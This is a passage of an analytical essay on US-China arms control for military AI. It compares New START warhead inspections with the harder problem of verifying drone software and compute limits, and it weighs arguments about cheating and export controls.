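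If Bessent is right, the leaders went well beyond nuclear weapons. But much depends on what "involved" means. Shugart lists the US Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile among weapons that can already select or distinguish targets autonomously. A person decides to launch it, but governments might disagree about whether that is enough involvement. Gottemoeller's complaint about the 2024 statement applies here too, and to a much wider range of weapons.

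Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen talks, thinks it's more useful to judge the September measures as voluntary confidence-building measures that might make accidental escalation less likely. She doesn't treat them as arms control because they have no means of enforcement or verification and wouldn't slow AI development or change the balance of power. Her standard is fair but much lower than the one for arms control, since two governments could in principle meet it and still use the channel only when it suited them.

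The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* still takes the 1998 agreement as a model for regular talks on AI. It argues that such talks can last if they have a narrow scope, meet on a fixed schedule and offer both sides something practical. This is evidence that the talks can survive, but it is harder to show that they prevent incidents.

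A broken agreement can still do some good. China and India had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, but deadly clashes broke out there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the death toll, because the two sides generally avoided using firearms. Shugart makes the same point but adds that cooperation has continued to deteriorate and that some Indians now consider the agreements almost meaningless.

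Another doubt is that AI changes too quickly for diplomats to keep up. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that how quickly armed forces can absorb AI matters more, and that they are slow to do so. It also expects the private sector's role to help in one respect, because companies' testing standards are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about slow armed forces is reasonable for nuclear command systems, the centre's main concern, but weaker for drones, which a military may be able to change with a software update.

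The two governments may also want to talk about different things. Writers at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by nonstate actors, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. The governments could probably agree on this most easily, since neither has to discuss its own forces. But a channel set up to warn about hackers wouldn't necessarily reach the naval officers deciding how to respond after an autonomous boat rams one of their ships.

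## Why software is harder to verify than missiles

A foreign crew can see whether an autonomous boat keeps its distance, so rules of conduct need little verification. A limit on what the boat's software may do is much harder to check. Gottemoeller warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* that limits on hardware would not be enough once software dominated, but other writers have supplied most of the reasons. Comparing an armed drone with the missiles New START inspectors used to examine shows those reasons most clearly.

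### Counting warheads

New START, now expired, capped deployed warheads, so inspectors needed to know how many each missile carried. Under the earlier START treaty they had checked only that a missile didn't exceed the maximum for its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The newer procedure appears in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. In outline, it went like this:

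1. Each country marked every missile with a permanent identifier and declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
2. Inspectors arrived in the country and named the base they wanted to visit. Within an hour the host had to stop missiles from leaving, keep closed silo doors shut, and start no work on adding or removing warheads.
3. The inspectors chose one missile. If it was in a silo, they could use a satellite receiver to confirm that the silo was the one they had picked.
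4. They watched the silo door open and kept the silo in sight while the host's crew prepared the front of the missile for viewing. The crew could do some of this work behind closed doors, but inspectors could check the room for other warheads before and afterwards.
5. Each inspector could look at the warheads for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, and compare the number with the declaration.

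The host could cover the warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the covers protected sensitive information but had to leave the number of warheads clear. An inspector could therefore learn that a missile carried three warheads but almost nothing about how they were built.

Under the annex, the host could also use a neutron detector to prove its claim that an object was not nuclear. Its staff first measured the background radiation, then added four times the square root of that count to get a threshold. With a background of 100 counts, an object passed if it gave 140 or fewer. Random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, so a non-nuclear object was very unlikely to fail.

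Each country could make only ten inspections of this kind a year, but a small random sample can still deter cheating. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared warhead, inspectors checking ten at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. The freeze on activity at the base mattered just as much, because without it the host could have removed the extra warheads while the inspectors were on their way.

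### The same procedure with a drone

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack by an armed drone. A country declares 200 drones at a base. Inspectors visit, count 200, and watch an operator approve a simulated attack. After they leave, the base installs an update that lets the drones fire without waiting for approval. The airframes, cameras, missiles and radios are unchanged, and a second count would again give 200. If the inspectors returned, the base might be able to reinstall the old version before they left the airport.

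Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that updating software is far quicker than building another missile. Rakotoarimanga (2026) likewise writes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that new software can change what a system does without visibly changing the physical infrastructure.

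Verification doesn't have to catch every violation, but it has to catch serious ones in time. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the standard that Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, proposed for nuclear treaties, which was to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Crews add warheads one missile at a time, which gives the other side a chance to notice. A software update could reach a whole fleet of drones overnight, and each extra copy would cost almost nothing.

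Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. But their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that could detect a dangerous system before it does harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

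Inspectors verifying a treaty on human approval would only need to establish whether a drone can fire without an operator, not predict everything an AI model might do. But even this depends on code that someone can change after the inspection.

Only part of this argument is Gottemoeller's. She notes that earlier treaties limited hardware that satellites could count, and concludes that such limits will not be enough for software. Writers on AI argue that software can change unseen, so counting drones would miss the capability that matters. They add that letting inspectors read the code would expose military secrets.

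### Inspecting code without giving away secrets

The secrecy problem is older than AI. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a state needs transparency to know that its rival is complying, but that "transparency might also reveal vulnerabilities" to exploit in an arms race or war. A government may refuse an inspection because it is violating the agreement, or because it is complying but doesn't want to show a rival how to defeat its weapons.

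In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) adds an example from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain trade secrets. These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also played a part.

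Drone software looks more like the fermenter. Code that shows whether a person must approve an attack may sit beside code that shows how the drone recognises a target, and seeing the targeting code would help an enemy design decoys. Under New START, covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing anything else about them, but an equivalent for software would have to be invented.

Mittelsteadt's proposal comes closest. He points out that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, sensors and weapons release, and that inspectors don't need to read them all. The owner would open up only the "verification zones", his term for the subsystems that a treaty bars AI from controlling. The rest could stay closed, and inspectors would assume it contained AI. They would then trace the commands that reach the weapons. The drone would pass if those commands could come only from a human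 source. If any could come from a closed part, inspectors couldn't rule out AI control.

This is a clever way to reduce what inspectors need to see. But a drone receives its operator's approval by radio, and a program at the ground station could send the same signal. The open zone would have to extend to the ground station and perhaps the network behind it, which would expose some of what the proposal was meant to keep secret.

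Inspectors would also need to know that the code stayed the same. Mittelsteadt suggests they record a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the code, and compare it with a new one later. Changing even one character of the code would produce a completely different hash. But a dishonest owner could supply the hash of the approved version while using another, so inspectors also need to be sure the drone is running the code they checked. He also suggests attaching a device that measures the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, since an unexpected pattern could mean that someone had changed the program. He presents these as ideas for engineers to test.

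Lamberth and Scharre see a danger in similar devices. An armed force might update its software for ordinary reasons just before a conflict, setting off an alert that its rival reads as a violation. An alternative is to build the approval step into hardware that software can't override, such as read-only memory. The owner would then have to replace a part to change that step, which is closer to the kind of problem arms inspectors understand. Without some solution of this kind, they regard inspections as a weak option.

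### What better sensors can and can't show

Gottemoeller is more hopeful about monitoring in general. She argues that the sensors and data analysis that threaten submarines and mobile missiles are also available to people negotiating limits, and that verification is "on the cusp of broad improvement".

She had been considering similar ideas for a decade. In *From Telegraph to Twitter*, Gottemoeller (2012) told students in Seattle that her State Department bureau was considering citizen-run monitoring projects, phone and tablet apps to help inspectors, and prize competitions for new ideas. In Helsinki that August, she imagined a network of tablets whose motion sensors could detect the tremor from an illegal nuclear test. She also cited a 2009 competition in which an MIT team used social networks to find ten red balloons across the United States in under nine hours.

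These are good ideas for finding physical things. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a balloon or a hidden missile has a location. Removing the approval step from a drone's software creates no tremor or object to locate, and more frequent satellite pictures of the drone wouldn't reveal the change.

Sensors can sometimes provide indirect evidence. If a drone attacks a target during an exercise while its radio link is jammed, an observer can infer that it didn't need an operator for that attack. But if every drone in the exercise waits for approval before attacking, the observer learns much less, because the owner may have another version of the software ready for war.

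One of the 2012 ideas does apply to software. In Helsinki, Gottemoeller credited the physicist Joseph Rotblat with a scheme for ordinary citizens, including whistle-blowers, to report violations. An engineer who installs a forbidden update knows about it even if no satellite can detect it. She acknowledged that such schemes depend on how free a country's citizens are and on protecting them from the authorities. They would therefore probably expose cheating in the United States more readily than in China or Russia, so Washington might hesitate to rely on them.

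In the 2021 essay, she also suggested adapting the rule against interfering with national technical means to cover large networks of new sensors. For AI, this could protect satellites that watch for data centres under construction. It would also protect satellites that can locate mobile missiles, and the essay is about the danger of locating them. Negotiators would have to decide whether a country that hides its missiles from those satellites is breaking the rule or sensibly protecting its deterrent.

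### Limiting the hardware instead

A treaty could limit something inspectors can see instead of the software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that attack people. Governments could ban all small armed drones, including those a person steers, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what the software did. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they were nuclear-armed.

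A complete ban would require everyone to give up otherwise permitted weapons along with the dangerous ones. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Small armed drones have become very valuable, as Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed, so such a ban looks unlikely.

Another possibility is to monitor the chips and data centres that companies use to train large AI models. A big training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is one of the few stages of AI development that outsiders might notice. Daley outlines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Data centres would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint technical body would compare them with inventories of chips. The agreement would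 give each country some warning of what the other was doing without requiring either to stop training.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about this approach. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, though weaker ones missed serious violations, most famously in Iraq. The strong systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors examined intermediate-range missiles before the two governments let them inspect long-range ones. Baker thinks hardware monitoring could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers develop secure ways to inspect chips and governments start with a limited system that they can expand. The historical record is encouraging, but it doesn't include violations that nobody discovered.

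Daley is more worried, and his warnings apply to Gottemoeller's hopes for better analysis. A rival could learn from records of chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in those records but would also help spies extract secrets from them, including from data collected years earlier. A government that fears this will hand over less. Its rival will then be less certain that the government is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the fear of spying worse.

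Technical progress doesn't necessarily break this cycle, because governments decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections.

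Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability": the inspected country can check that a system reveals whether the country is complying and as little else as possible. Warhead covers did this with cloth or a hard shell. He admits that nobody knows whether it would work for computing hardware against a determined state. The two countries may not trust the same chips, either. The LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that rivals could accept physical inspections but probably not shared chips. It describes a system that passes data as light, so each side can read the signal with its own electronics.

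AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, draws a more modest lesson from past arms control. It considers AI rules most feasible when governments rely on several compliance measures, none of them very intrusive. This might keep Daley's cycle from starting, but it would leave more doubt about compliance.

Limits on computing would also need regular revision. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a training run that once crossed the threshold would need only a sixteenth of the computing three years later, putting it far below the limit. Daley adds that some newer models improve by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a limit on training wouldn't cover.

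More fundamentally, hardware monitoring won't show whether an air force has put a powerful model in charge of a weapon, though it may show that the country has trained one. A drone may also need only a small model that no training threshold would cover.

### Cheating

Some critics see these difficulties as a reason not to negotiate at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI doesn't suit what they call "count-and-cap" verification, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also regard computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity as unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. According to a closing note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one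 of the authors.

They expect China to cheat on a treaty. They think American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that China didn't. China is also behind in advanced chips and models, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and for China they rely mainly on its record with trade agreements. They would rather the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips, manufacturing tools and expertise.

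Lamberth and Scharre make a strong point about inventories, and the drone example supports it. They are less convincing about computing hardware. A government that wants to keep chips out of China has to know where chips are going, and much of that information would also help verify a limit. Their own evidence of smuggling and of Chinese access through cloud services shows that this is hard under either policy. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's agreement, and Lamberth and Scharre think they could work even if some chips get through, because a developer needs so many.

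Gottemoeller told the Senate in December 2025 that State Department reports documented constant Russian cheating on nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. But she argued that the United States knows when Russia is complying because it doesn't depend on treaty inspections alone, and said that "when we discover Russian non-compliance, we can and do take action." The United States used its own sensors to discover the tests of the missile that violated the INF Treaty, and eventually withdrew from the treaty.

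Gottemoeller was talking about nuclear weapons. Her argument probably extends to large data centres, because a country that secretly built one would need land, power and equipment that sensors or intelligence agencies might detect. The argument would be weaker if the country spread the work over many smaller sites.

Methods for verifying missiles extend poorly to the software in a weapon. Russia had to fly its missile to find out whether it worked, and the flights revealed it. An air force can test a drone's new attack program in a simulator, inside an ordinary building. A spy or hacker might still find out, but the government they informed might not be able to publish the information without exposing its source. The accused country could also restore the permitted version before anyone came to inspect it. Russia refused for years to acknowledge a missile that physically existed, and a change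 in code would be easier to deny.

Even after detecting the missile, the United States responded slowly, staying in the treaty for about six years after Gottemoeller first raised the violation. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Washington could keep monitoring the Russian missile after finding it, but it would have no reliable way to find every copy of a model.
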